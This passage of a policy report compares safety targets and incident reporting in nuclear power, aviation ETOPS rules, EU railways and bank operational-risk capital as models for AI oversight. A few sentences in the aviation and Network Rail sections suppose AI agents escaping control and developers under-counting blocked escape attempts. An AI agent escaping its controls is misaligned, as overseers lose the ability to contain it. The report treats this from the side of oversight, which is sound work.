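The NRC's explanation is that plants have become safer, and there is good evidence for this. Since 2020 there have been about half as many scrams per year as in the first five years of the process, and scrams are hard to hide or reinterpret. But as the fleet improves, a plant can also fall further behind the others without crossing a boundary based on the fleet of the 1990s. The NRC could redraw the line from recent data, but if it kept doing so, about 5% of plants would always be white however safe they became. The advisory committee had told the NRC in 1999 that it should choose thresholds based on their purpose. The old line is now too loose for finding plants that have fallen behind the others, but if the aim is to confirm that plants are safe enough, a mostly green fleet is a good result.

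### Disputes over what counts

NEI writes the guideline that tells owners how to count, and owners can submit questions about difficult cases. By the guideline's fifth revision, NEI's list of these questions was numbered past 420. NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) includes a case about whether it should count against the Fort Calhoun plant that its emergency sirens had lost power because of a flood.

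Time out of service can be just as hard to measure. If a pump fails a monthly test, it may have broken the day before or just after the previous test. The original indicators included an estimate of this undetected downtime, so a plant's result depended partly on a guess.

Inspection findings have a similar problem. The NRC's regional offices once differed widely in how many minor findings they recorded, and the gap peaked in 2013. The number of minor findings fell after the agency gave inspectors new guidance and training in 2015. NRC staff could not attribute the whole fall to safer plants, so they gave these findings less weight when they reviewed the oversight process. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the NRC has since added numerical thresholds to make inspectors' decisions more consistent.

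### What the indicators miss

Before the process began, NRC staff tested the indicators on 17 reactors whose performance the agency had already judged. The indicators generally separated the best from the worst but were less useful for those in between. For five of the six tested reactors on the NRC's watch list of poor performers, the staff concluded that inspection was more likely than the indicators to have revealed the problems. Some plants had design problems, for which there was no valid indicator.

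Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio that the NRC had judged average, was green on every indicator for which the staff had data. In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the high-pressure coolant. The indicator for coolant leaks turned white only when leakage reached half the rate a plant's license allowed, so a slow leak could do damage for years while the indicator stayed green.

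The NRC had never claimed the indicators covered everything. In the 1999 paper, it expected a few serious events to occur with little or no warning from the indicators, and it relied on inspectors to cover areas such as design. This is a fair reply to the charge that the indicators failed at Davis-Besse. It also means a green record is weak grounds for reducing inspection of things the indicators do not measure.

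### The changes of 2025–26

The NRC is now reducing inspection, under pressure from a 2024 law and from Executive Order 14300. Its staff originally planned to develop a broader set of indicators and then to cut inspections in the areas those indicators covered. They dropped the plan to revise the indicators completely after industry representatives said the NRC already had access to the plant data it needed. The staff worked on the inspections instead and now intend to review the existing indicators one by one.

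In February 2026, NRC staff proposed changes that, together with some already approved, would cut direct inspection hours by 38%. They cited the fall in scrams and non-green indicators, and a drop of about 60% since 2000 in the yearly number of events that could have led to core damage. They acknowledged that there is no exact way to calculate how many inspection hours a given level of performance requires. The improvement also came under the old level of inspection, so it is not evidence of how plants would perform with less.

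The NRC staff also proposed ending the separate procedure for verifying owners' indicator data and moving its important parts into other inspections. They argued that inspectors had found very few violations and few of the errors had changed an indicator's color. They also proposed merging the procedure on maintenance effectiveness into others. At least two inspectors would remain stationed at every plant.

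The commissioners approved the proposals in March 2026, with some changes. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) cut engineering inspections further than the staff had asked, from once a year to once every three years. It also ordered a review of the combined effects of these and other regulatory changes, with a target date of December 2028, and allowed the staff to adjust inspections again if safety declines significantly.

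## Airline engine shutdown limits and safety performance targets

US aviation law has two ways of setting safety targets. For twin-engine airliners that fly far from an airport, Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulations set numerical limits on engine shutdowns. For most other risks, the FAA requires each airline to choose its own safety objectives and measure its progress. Only the engine rules require companies to pool their data and compare a rate with a fixed number.

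### Why shutdown rates matter

For many years, the FAA generally barred twin-engine airliners from routes more than one hour's flight from a suitable airport. The FAA's *Airworthiness standards* attributes this limit to concerns about engine and aircraft reliability. The agency could authorize exceptions, called ETOPS, for extended operations. An airline with 180-minute ETOPS approval can fly up to three hours from a suitable airport.

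If one engine on a twin-engine plane stops, the other has to last until landing. Suppose engines shut down at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours. On an eight-hour flight, the chance that one of the two stops is 16 × 0.00002, or about 1 in 3,000. If this always happened three hours from an airport, the chance of the second engine stopping on the way would be 3 × 0.00002, or about 1 in 17,000. Multiplying these gives the chance of losing both engines, roughly 1 in 50 million flights. The shutdown rate enters the calculation twice, so doubling it makes losing both engines four times as likely.

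The calculation assumes that the engines fail independently. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines can make that assumption false, and limiting the average shutdown rate would not prevent such a mistake. The FAA therefore restricts work on both engines during the same maintenance visit. If an airline cannot avoid such work, it must use a different technician for each engine or have a second qualified person supervise, and then test the result.

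### The airline's rate and the world fleet's rate

Two regulations set the limits. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS*, section 121.374, covers each airline's own engines. The FAA's *ETOPS reporting requirements*, section 21.4, covers all aircraft worldwide with the same combination of airframe and engine. Both use a 12-month rolling average, so each month's figure covers the year up to that point.

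| Longest permitted diversion | Airline's own limit, shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | World-fleet limit, shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 at first, then 0.02 once all ETOPS airlines have made the required corrections |
| More than 120 and up to 180 minutes | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.01 |

(The middle row also covers diversions of up to 207 minutes in the North Pacific.)

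An airline that exceeds its shutdown limit must review its operations for common causes and systemic errors. Within 30 days, it must send the FAA a report on its investigation and any necessary corrective action. Exceeding the limit is not itself a violation. Airlines must also separately report every unplanned shutdown within 96 hours, whatever their shutdown rate, and the FAA must find the corrective action acceptable.

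The world-fleet limit works as a safety target for manufacturers, who must issue service information to airlines, as appropriate, to keep the shutdown rate at or below it. Aircraft and engine manufacturers report to the FAA every month, or every quarter if their record is good enough. Their reports cover flight hours as well as shutdowns, so the FAA gets the exposure data that crash reports for automated vehicles lack. The world-fleet rate counts shutdowns from all causes except planned training, so a manufacturer cannot lower it by blaming an airline's mechanics. Nuclear plant owners, by contrast, could keep a failure out of their count by classing it as not preventable.

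The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix P to Part 121* connects the two limits. Before the FAA approves an airline for ETOPS, the airline must be able to show that it can achieve and maintain the reliability required of the world fleet. After approval, it monitors its engines against its own limit, which is looser in most cases. The looser limit is useful because chance affects one airline's shutdown rate much more than the world fleet's.

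### How airlines earned longer diversions

The FAA extended the permitted distance as engines built up a service record. The Federal Register (2003), the US government's official journal, describes the FAA's method before it wrote ETOPS into its main regulations. Approval for 120 minutes normally required at least 250,000 engine hours across the world fleet, though the FAA could accept fewer if other evidence made up for the shortfall. Approval for 180 minutes normally required at least a year of reliable operation at 120 minutes.

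An engine with a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours would average five shutdowns in 250,000 hours, which is enough for a rough estimate. An airline with three twin-engine aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would need more than ten years to collect that much experience alone. The FAA could decide much sooner by using the world fleet's record.

In 1994 the FAA set special conditions under which the new Boeing 777 could qualify for 180-minute ETOPS at the same time as its basic certification, without the usual service record. Section 21.4 now requires manufacturers that use this early route to report, track and resolve problems for at least the first 250,000 world-fleet engine hours. These problems include events short of a shutdown, such as a precautionary reduction in thrust. For twin-engine aircraft, manufacturers must continue tracking until the shutdown rate meets the target and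 the FAA decides it is stable.

For a new version of an already approved aircraft, the FAA can let the manufacturer limit this tracking to new engines and changed systems. AI developers would find it harder to limit tracking, because retraining can change a model's behavior in many areas at once.

The FAA codified ETOPS in 2007. AeroSavvy's *Significant Changes* (2015) explains that the new rule let airlines fly suitable, approved twin-engine aircraft between virtually any two points on earth. An undated Defense Daily article puts the fleet's shutdown rate at 0.01 per 1,000 hours when the requirement was 0.02. Engines clearly became reliable enough for much longer flights, but the rule may not be the only cause. Manufacturers and airlines also had commercial reasons to avoid shutdowns, though the promise of longer routes gave them another.

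Defense Daily also points out that pilots often throttle a troubled engine back to idle instead of shutting it down, and that the shutdown rate excludes these cases. It suggests tracking a second rate that includes them. Airlines already have to report when they cannot get the desired thrust from an engine, so the FAA may learn of many such events, but they do not count towards the airline's limit. A limit on agent escapes would have the same weakness if developers did not count agents they stopped just before escape.

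### One shutdown in a small fleet

The airline with three aircraft logs 3 × 2 × 4,000, or 24,000, engine hours a year. One shutdown gives it a rate of 1/24, or about 0.042 per 1,000 hours, which exceeds the limit of 0.03 for 180-minute ETOPS. Unless the airline flies more, its rate will stay above the limit until the shutdown drops out of the 12-month average. A single shutdown puts any fleet with fewer than about 33,000 engine hours a year over that limit.

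The airline may have done nothing wrong. If its true rate were only 0.01, it would have about a 21% chance of at least one shutdown in a year. A year with no shutdowns would not prove much either, since an airline of this size with a true rate of 0.06, twice the limit, would have about a 24% chance of having none.

Large airlines have the opposite problem, because their shutdown rate can double without exceeding the limit. An airline with 100 such aircraft logs 800,000 engine hours a year and can have 24 shutdowns before it exceeds 0.03. If its true rate doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, it will average 16 shutdowns a year instead of 8. It would then exceed the limit in only about 2% of years, even though a doubling across that many engine hours should worry its engineers.

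The rule is workable because its first consequence is a review. A small airline can check whether one shutdown had a wider cause, but could hardly accept losing its routes after one unlucky event. The FAA also sees each shutdown report and the world-fleet data, so it can look for patterns that no single airline has enough flights to detect.

### Objectives that airlines choose themselves

A safety management system is a company's organized way of finding hazards, controlling risks and checking that the controls work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Management Systems*, known as Part 5, requires scheduled airlines, charter operators, air tour operators and most aircraft manufacturers to have one. Airlines that already had one had until May 2025 to bring it up to the current standard. Existing charter operators and manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply.

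Under Part 5, a company must state its safety objectives, collect data on its operations and assess its performance against the objectives. It must also have a confidential system for employees to report hazards without fear of reprisal. But the regulation defines a safety objective as "a measurable goal or desirable outcome related to safety", so an objective need not be a number. Part 5 does not set a minimum level of performance or require alarm levels.

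The rule also does not explicitly require an airline to use pooled industry data. The airline must analyze its own data and "any other relevant data with respect to its operations, products, and services". An inspector could argue that this includes another airline's experience with the same aircraft, but the airline could reply that the phrase lets it decide what is relevant. The nuclear maintenance rule is stronger here because it at least mentions industry-wide operating experience.

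Part 5 does require companies to share some hazard information. A company that finds a hazard in its operating environment must notify any organization it works with that could address the hazard. It must also investigate hazards that others report to it. These duties can spread warnings between companies, but they do not produce an industry rate that an airline could compare with its own.

### Alarm levels from past data

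Under ICAO's safety management standard, Annex 19, airlines have measured their performance against indicators and targets that they choose. A common way to add alarm levels is to use the mean and standard deviation of an operator's past results. The standard deviation measures how widely the results vary. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* gives an example with annual rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the next year's alarm levels, set one, two and three standard deviations above the mean, are 3.5, 4 and 4.5.

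Under the 2013 edition of ICAO's Safety Management Manual, a single month above the highest of the three levels triggers an alert, as do two months in a row above the middle level or three in a row above the lowest. This lets an operator respond to a persistent moderate rise without reacting to every bad month.

The method works poorly for rare events. Suppose an airline had one serious event last year. The monthly mean is about 0.08 and the standard deviation about 0.28, which puts even the highest alarm level at about 0.9. A single event in any month this year would exceed that level, just as one engine shutdown can put a small fleet over its limit.

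A second problem is that the operator sets its own standard. An airline with a poor and erratic record gets higher alarm levels than one with a consistently good record. If the operator recalculates the levels from the previous year's data, a slow deterioration also raises the next year's levels. For example, an indicator with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has its first alarm level at 3.5. If the mean rises to 3.2 without setting off the alarm, and the standard deviation stays the same, the next year's level becomes 3.7. Fleet data would help because the airline could see that others had not got worse.

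The Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Performance Indicators* (2025) treats a rate below the alarm level as acceptable but uses a separate target to push for improvement. Without that target, an airline whose rate stayed just under the alarm level would have no reason to improve.

ICAO is now relying less on mandatory targets. Its *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) contains changes that apply from November 26, 2026. The old text required airlines to verify their performance against indicators and targets, and recommended that governments check that these were acceptable. The new text requires airlines to measure their performance and their progress towards objectives, and mentions targets only in a note on guidance. Governments must set indicators for their own aviation systems, but need targets only "where appropriate".

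ICAO also dropped the requirement for each government to define an "acceptable level of safety performance" for its aviation system. It says governments had trouble establishing one, and it expects aviation authorities and companies to need two to five years to learn to measure performance well. Many governments struggled to choose meaningful numbers even though aviation has had flight records and accident investigators for decades, which is a reason not to require AI developers by law to set numerical targets straight away.

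### Reports from pilots and data from aircraft

An airline or regulator can learn from others only if people report what went wrong. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew narrowly avoided hitting high ground near Washington's Dulles airport after misunderstanding an approach clearance. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and crashed, killing all 92 people on board.

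The FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly in response. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts can contact the reporter for more detail before they remove identifying information and add the report to a public database. They also send hazard alerts to the FAA and others who can act on them.

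The FAA encourages reports by offering limited immunity. When it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will waive a fine or license suspension if the person reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the person must not have committed another in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a lack of competence. Some proposals for AI incident reporting include similar safe harbors.

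Annex 19 has comparable protections for voluntary reports. Governments must not use these reports in disciplinary, civil or criminal proceedings unless an exception applies, such as evidence of gross negligence or willful misconduct. ICAO only recommends extending the protection to mandatory reports. Governments can still use information from either kind of report to correct a hazard.

NASA warns that the number of reports on a problem does not show how common it is. People choose whether to report, and someone who fears a penalty has more reason to report than someone who noticed a hazard but broke no rule. The reports are good for discovering how things go wrong, but a regulator could not use them to calibrate a target.

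The FAA and the industry started a second pool in 2007, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS). Airlines voluntarily contribute data from aircraft recorders and reports from employees. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, runs the program and removes details that would identify an airline or crew. The recorders also capture uneventful flights, so ASIAS can calculate how often an event occurs. An airline can compare its own rate of unstable landing approaches, for example, with a combined rate for the industry.

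It is hard to say how many accidents ASIAS has prevented. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, the government and industry group that uses its data, reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Most of that fall came before ASIAS existed, so it is better evidence for cooperation on known causes of accidents than for ASIAS itself.

### The warnings before the Washington collision

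On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes there. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concludes that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not analyze the danger sufficiently or act promptly to correct it. Local air traffic controllers and helicopter operators had also raised concerns, but the FAA had not acted on their recommendations.

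The NTSB's preliminary report counted 15,214 close encounters between October 2021 and December 2024, when the airport had 944,179 commercial flight operations. In 85 of them, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other. That is about 16 close encounters per 1,000 operations, and about one very close encounter per 11,000. AI regulators mostly lack both kinds of data used here, the number of near misses and the number of operations in which they could have occurred.

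Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds* reports that such events were reviewed case by case. Reviewed that way, each encounter can look like an isolated event that ended safely, however many there have been. The ETOPS rule avoids this by making the rate itself a reason for a review. The FAA was also supposed to review helicopter routes every year, but the NTSB found no evidence that it had done so.

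The FAA would have needed an agreed definition of a close encounter before it could choose an alarm level. Price (2026) explains in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that ASIAS supplied initial estimates of close encounters near the airport that conflicted with later ones. The NTSB formed a special group to establish what data existed, who could see it and how they had used it. Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) also stresses that many smaller problems contributed to the accident, so an alarm level alone would not have addressed them all.

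The Army had no flight-data monitoring program for helicopters near major airports and took only a limited part in safety reporting systems, so it didn't notice that its helicopters routinely flew above the permitted altitude on their route. FedScoop quotes the NTSB's finding that "limited access to and use of" the available data on close encounters made it harder for government and industry to identify the hazard.

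The FAA was also in an unusual position, because it both regulates aviation safety and runs US air traffic control. An airline that exceeds its engine shutdown limit has to explain itself to a separate agency, whereas the FAA's air traffic staff answered to the same agency that would have had to order the helicopter route moved. The NTSB could recommend changes but not impose them.

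## European railway safety targets and under-reported injuries in Britain

Each year the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) compares every member country's accident record with a safety limit, which EU law sets by a formula based mainly on that country's own past record. A plan to pool data on individual railway companies and assess each one was still a draft in June 2026. One risk of the plan is that companies will under-report injuries. At the British company Network Rail, more than a third of the reportable lost-time injuries in two divisions went unreported while the company was judging managers and contractors by injury rates.

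### How the EU calculates the limits

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 June 2009* (2009) sets out the method, which measures harm in "fatalities and weighted serious injuries" and counts one serious injury as a tenth of a death. An accident that kills two people and seriously injures five therefore scores 2.5. For each country, ERA adds up a year's harm from significant accidents, which are those above set thresholds of injury, damage or disruption, and usually divides the total by the kilometers that trains ran. It does this separately for passengers, employees, level crossing users, trespassers and other people, and also for everyone together.

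From these yearly rates ERA calculates a national reference value, the highest rate the country may have in that category. The value is a weighted average in which unusual years count for less:

reference value = Σ(*wᵢ* × *rᵢ*) / Σ*wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = 1/|*rᵢ* − *r̄*|

Here *rᵢ* is the rate in year *i* and *r̄* is the plain average of all the years. A year whose rate equals the average would get infinite weight, so ERA treats any distance below 1% of the average as 1%. If a country had no harm in more than two of the years, the formula does not apply, and ERA chooses a value after consulting the country.

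The pooled European record has little effect on countries' limits. Each category also has a common safety target for the whole EU, which is either the highest reference value of any country or ten times the European average, whichever is lower. If the average is 0.3 per million train-kilometers and the worst country's reference value is 2, the common target is 2, which is no stricter than any country's own limit. It would tighten the worst country's limit only if that country's reference value were above 3.

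Most countries' limits are therefore based on their own past records, so a country with a poor record gets a looser limit than one with a good record. Airlines that base alarm levels on their own data have the same problem. The Commission said the first set of targets was meant to keep safety from getting worse in any country. The method suits that aim better than it would suit bringing the worst countries up to the average.

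### The yearly test

ERA tests each country in up to four steps:

1. ERA takes the latest year's rate and a weighted average of the last five years. If either is no higher than the reference value, the country passes.
2. If both are higher, the country still passes as long as the five-year average is within 20% of the reference value. If it is not, ERA asks for details of the worst single accident in the recent data. If that accident was more severe than any in the data behind the reference value, ERA removes it and calculates the average again.
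3. If the average is still too high, ERA checks whether this is the country's first such failure in three years.
4. ERA also checks whether significant accidents per train-kilometer have become more frequent than chance would explain, using the Poisson distribution.

The last two steps determine whether the verdict is acceptable performance, possible deterioration or probable deterioration. If deterioration is possible, the country must send the Commission a report on the likely causes. If it is probable, the country must also submit, "if appropriate", a plan for reducing the risk. The decision does not provide for fines or place any duty on individual railway companies.

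### One crash in a small country

In this invented example, trains in a small country run 20 million kilometers a year. The reference value for all groups of people combined is a harm score of 0.5 per million train-kilometers, which allows a score of 10 a year. The country stays close to that score for four years, but in the fifth year a crash kills 40 people.

| Year | Harm score | Distance from the average of 18 | Weight |
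|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 11 | 7 | 0.143 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 50 | 32 | 0.031 |

The plain average is 18, which is 80% over the limit of 10. The weighted average is only 12.4, because the crash year has about a quarter of the weight of a normal year. The country fails the first step because both 50 and 12.4 are above the limit. The weighted average is also slightly above 12, the most that the 20% tolerance allows.

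If no accident in the reference data was as severe, ERA removes the crash. The fifth year's score falls to 10, the weighted average becomes 10, and the country's performance is acceptable. If the reference data included a worse crash, ERA could not remove this one, and the country would go on to the last two steps. It would probably do well there, because the fourth step counts accidents, so a crash that kills 40 people counts once.

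This leniency makes sense, since one crash in a small country, like one engine shutdown in a small airline fleet, may be due to chance. But a single crash can reveal a fault in signaling or training that affects the whole network. Accident investigators have to find such faults, because the test doesn't help find them.

The first step is harder to defend, because one good year in a small country can easily be luck. A country with scores of 20, 20, 20, 20 and 9 would pass because its latest score was below the limit of 10, even though the previous four were twice the limit.

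### Old reference values

The European Commission adopted the current targets in 2012 for the period from 2011 to 2015. The method bases their reference values on accidents between 2004 and 2009. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Report Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2025) still used these targets. It was the agency's sixteenth yearly assessment and covered 25 EU countries and Norway, with data from 2019 to 2023. For example, a country whose harm score had fallen from 10 to 5 since the reference years could let it rise to 12 and still pass.

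The European Union Agency for Railways' *Report Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2026) names outdated reference values among the method's known weaknesses and refers readers to a separate evaluation of the method. The US reactor thresholds have become outdated in the same way.

The targets themselves may now change. In June 2026 the Commission presented national governments with a draft mandate for ERA to review them together with the EU's other common safety methods, according to Transportstyrelsen's *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (2026). (Transportstyrelsen is the Swedish Transport Agency.)

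### The plan to assess individual railways

A national average can hide one railway company's poor safety record if other companies do well. Work began in 2019 on a method for assessing individual operators, meaning train companies and the firms that manage track. ERA consulted on a first version in *Common Safety Methods on the assessment of Safety Level and Safety Performance* (2020). The work later stalled, partly because it was unclear who would pay for the shared database, and the Commission revived it with a new draft in October 2025.

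Under the European Commission's draft *Annexes to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2025), operators would use common codes to report accidents and what EU rail law calls incidents, which are roughly near misses. They would also report how much traffic they ran, so that ERA could calculate rates. ERA would use these reports to assess each operator's safety level.

Operators would also rate how well they manage their safety measures, from 1 to 5, and supply evidence. To claim level 3 for planning, an operator would have to describe its ten most important measures and state how often it expects each to work when needed. These figures would be close to safety targets, and ERA could compare them with pooled reports of failed measures.

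A group of analysts would study the pool and recommend improvements. According to Transportstyrelsen's notes of a June meeting, *Commission Expert Group on the implementation of the technical pillar* (2026), the Commission explained that anyone who did not follow a harmonized recommendation would have to give reasons. Unlike the US nuclear maintenance rule, this arrangement would clearly put the burden of justification on the operator.

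### Who objected

Railways and infrastructure managers had doubts early on. In *CER/EIM position on the CSM ASLP implementation* (2021), CER and EIM supported better sharing of safety data but questioned how much operators could learn from the data they could see. In December 2025 eleven industry associations, including CER and EIM, wrote to the Commission in *Sector stakeholder view on the forthcoming adoption of the CSM ASLP* (2025). They wanted an updated cost assessment and no new reporting duties until the database demonstrably worked. They also asked for clear legal protection for people and organizations that supply information, and for a fuller explanation of how ERA would calculate an operator's safety level.

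Sweden made the most detailed counterproposal. Under it, countries would keep their own databases and regularly send ERA harmonized data from them. Operators would have to report a near miss only if it could credibly have led to death, injury or costly damage. Sweden's transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, also argued that ERA would intrude on the work of national safety authorities if it assessed individual operators. Denmark's authority supported the principles of the Swedish proposal, while some others preferred the Commission's draft.

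The Commission replied that a near-miss report would need only four or five pieces of information, and that a system meant for learning had to cover everything. The chair told the Swedish delegates that they were exaggerating the cost and should ask their aviation colleagues why collecting every near miss was worthwhile.

The expected number of near misses was unclear. ERA had given a figure of 140,000 events for 2020. One country asked whether that could be right for the whole EU, since its infrastructure manager alone had reported nearly 60,000. ERA answered that the reporting duty covered only direct causes of accidents, about 100,000 a year.

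The Commission made concessions. It extended the deadline for a first accident report from 24 hours to 72, and the third draft phases in the reporting duties. Operators would start reporting serious accidents three years after the regulation enters into force, other accidents after four years and near misses after five. If the regulation entered into force in 2027, the pool would have no compulsory near-miss data until 2032.

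The third draft also dropped a requirement that national authorities have processes for verifying operators' reports. Sweden welcomed this change. Its transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, had argued before the February meeting that checking would be a lot of work for the authorities and that each operator should answer for its own data. But another country feared in June that it would have less power to correct railway companies if they reported directly to the EU database. It warned that companies do not always report correctly, and Britain's experience supports this.

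### Missing injuries at Network Rail

Network Rail runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure. In early 2011 it had about 35,000 employees, and about 65,500 contractors' staff worked on its projects. British law required it to report major injuries, such as broken bones and amputations, as well as injuries that kept someone from normal work for more than three days, known as lost-time injuries.

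In April 2010 the Office of Rail Regulation, the industry's regulator, noticed that Network Rail's figures for the previous year showed only about one lost-time injury for each major injury. There should have been at least two, because less serious injuries normally outnumber serious ones. Network Rail checked its data and found that staff had misclassified some injuries. The union Unite pressed the company to do more, and gave its chairman figures suggesting that contractors had failed to report around 700 incidents, according to SHP's *Network Rail's accident-reporting system under scrutiny* (2010). The chairman then asked the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), the rail industry's safety body, to investigate.

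RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) estimates that 500 to 600 lost-time injuries, or 37% to 42% of the total, went unreported between 2005/06 and 2009/10 in two divisions, maintenance and infrastructure projects. RSSB inferred this from the ratio of lost-time injuries to major injuries. Based on similar industries and Network Rail's own reports from before and after the problem, it expected 270 to 300 lost-time injuries for every 100 major injuries. Its percentages imply that the two divisions reported only about 170 for every 100. Some major injuries were also missing from the regulator's figures, so the true shortfall may have been larger.

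The regulator could spot the gap because serious injuries, such as broken legs, are harder to hide than minor ones, such as strained backs. The EU's harm measure is also harder to under-report because it counts only deaths and serious injuries. Lost-time injuries give a steadier rate but are much easier to leave out. An AI regulator could similarly compare reports of serious and less serious incidents. If a developer reported several agent escapes but hardly any blocked attempts, the regulator could reasonably ask how the developer recorded blocked attempts. It would first need to know the normal ratio, which nobody has established.

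### Why people stopped reporting

RSSB concluded that most of the under-reporting was deliberate. Some front-line workers chose not to report injuries they knew they should. Some managers used incentives to discourage reports, and some contractors had unwritten policies against reporting. This happened because staff and contractors felt pressure, and in some cases fear, about the consequences of reporting.

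RSSB traced the fear partly to the company's safety strategy, which relied on numerical targets, league tables and contract terms linked to the number of reported injuries. It also blamed frequent reorganizations, a strict sick leave policy, and cost-cutting that led contractors to use more workers without guaranteed hours. Those workers had an obvious reason to fear adding an injury to the count.

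Meanwhile the injury rate was falling, which directors attributed to better protective equipment, better working practices and the motivating effect of the league tables. Some of the improvement may have been real, but the directors could not tell how much, because the league tables also gave people a reason to hide injuries.

The evidence on motives comes mainly from 81 interviews and 36 usable contacts through a confidential reporting line, which RSSB did not treat as a statistical sample. People with a complaint were more likely to call the line. But some managers deliberately kept the notice about the line from their staff, so RSSB probably heard from fewer people than it could have.

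Bonuses attracted the most public anger. SHP's *Fear led to Network Rail RIDDOR irregularities* (2011) reports that Unite had fiercely criticized the company for paying seven directors bonuses that depended partly on safety performance. RSSB found only an indirect link between bonuses and the injury rate, which was not part of a bonus formula but could be considered by the pay committee and by those who assessed some managers' performance. RSSB did not think this had been a significant cause of under-reporting, and found no evidence that directors or senior managers had told staff to hide injuries. If that is right, banning safety bonuses would have done little to fix under-reporting.

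RSSB defended numerical targets in principle, arguing that they can work in a company that treats a missed target as a chance to learn. It blamed the under-reporting on the combination of targets and Network Rail's culture. This is plausible, but it would be difficult to base a law on, because a regulator cannot easily tell in advance which companies have the right culture. Penalties for failing to report, such as those US regulators can impose over automated-vehicle crashes, would not solve the problem either, because the regulator first has to discover that a report is missing.

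### What changed afterwards

Reporting recovered quickly. From the summer of 2010, once the problem was public, the two divisions reported about 2.7 lost-time injuries for each major one. Network Rail started a system for reporting "close calls", its term for near misses, and agreed with the unions that workers could report accidents and near misses without fear of sanctions. RSSB planned to correct its published safety statistics, which had relied on the incomplete data.

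The company and the regulator also began to check contractors' reports. The Office of Rail Regulation's *AO/022 Data assurance 2011-2012, Q3 Safety Risk Report* describes an audit that extended the checks from main contractors to subcontractors and labor agencies. For its *Review of Safety Data, 2012-13* (2013), the engineering firm Arup sent auditors to six contractors to examine how they reported injuries.

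Near-miss reporting took longer to build up. According to RailStaff's *…a handful of rules together with the right Safety Culture* (2012), Network Rail received about 1,200 near-miss and close-call reports in 2011, compared with around 35,000 a year at the oil company Shell. The comparison is rough because the companies differ in size and type of work. Gareth Llewellyn of Network Rail, who made the comparison, took the low number as a sign of a poor safety culture. A few years earlier, Network Rail's directors had interpreted a fall in injury reports as evidence that its safety culture was good.

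## Bank capital requirements calibrated on pooled loss data

From 2004, international banking standards let a bank calculate its own capital requirement for fraud, lawsuits and failed systems, as long as it took other banks' losses into account. Other banks' losses could directly raise the capital a bank legally had to hold. In 2017 regulators agreed to withdraw the method because the models had become too complicated and their results could not be compared between banks.

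### Capital for the worst year in a thousand

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders can lose before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators from major economies, sets standards for how much capital a bank should hold, and countries write these into their own rules. The committee took up operational risk after a rogue trader brought down Barings Bank in 1995. It defines operational risk as the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The definition includes legal costs but not harm to the bank's reputation.

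The Basel II standards of 2004 offered three ways to calculate the capital. The simplest took 15% of a bank's average annual income, and the second used rates of 12% to 18%, depending on the line of business. Under the third, the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), a bank built its own model and held enough capital to cover its losses in all but the worst year in a thousand, a confidence level of 99.9%. Basel II left the choice to national regulators, and the US required the AMA for large banks.

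Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2014), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, explain that an AMA model had to include four kinds of information: the bank's own losses, losses at other banks, experts' scenarios of what could go wrong, and indicators of the bank's business environment and controls. In practice, a bank usually decided separately for each category of loss whether to add external data. It needed that data most where losses were rare and very large, because it had few such losses of its own on record.

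Sands, Liao and Ma (2016) estimated in *Rethinking Operational Risk Capital Requirements* that the 30 most important global banks held about $411 billion of capital against operational risk under all three methods.

### How banks share losses

Banks could get external data from news reports or from each other. News reports name the bank and describe what happened, so a modeler can judge whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. But few banks publicize their losses, so these records are far from complete.

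ORX, a bank-owned consortium, has pooled loss data since 2002. In 2014 it had 65 members in 20 countries and records of about 350,000 losses. Members had to report every loss above €20,000 and assign it to a line of business and to one of seven types of event, such as external fraud. ORX's *Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2011) let members use other definitions internally but required them to submit data in the common form. ORX removed the banks' identities and sent the combined records back to the members.

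According to ORX's *Operational risk loss data exchange*, only members can see the global data, so a bank must share its own loss data to study its rivals' losses. Anonymity makes banks more willing to report, but it also makes careless or incomplete submissions harder for other members to notice.

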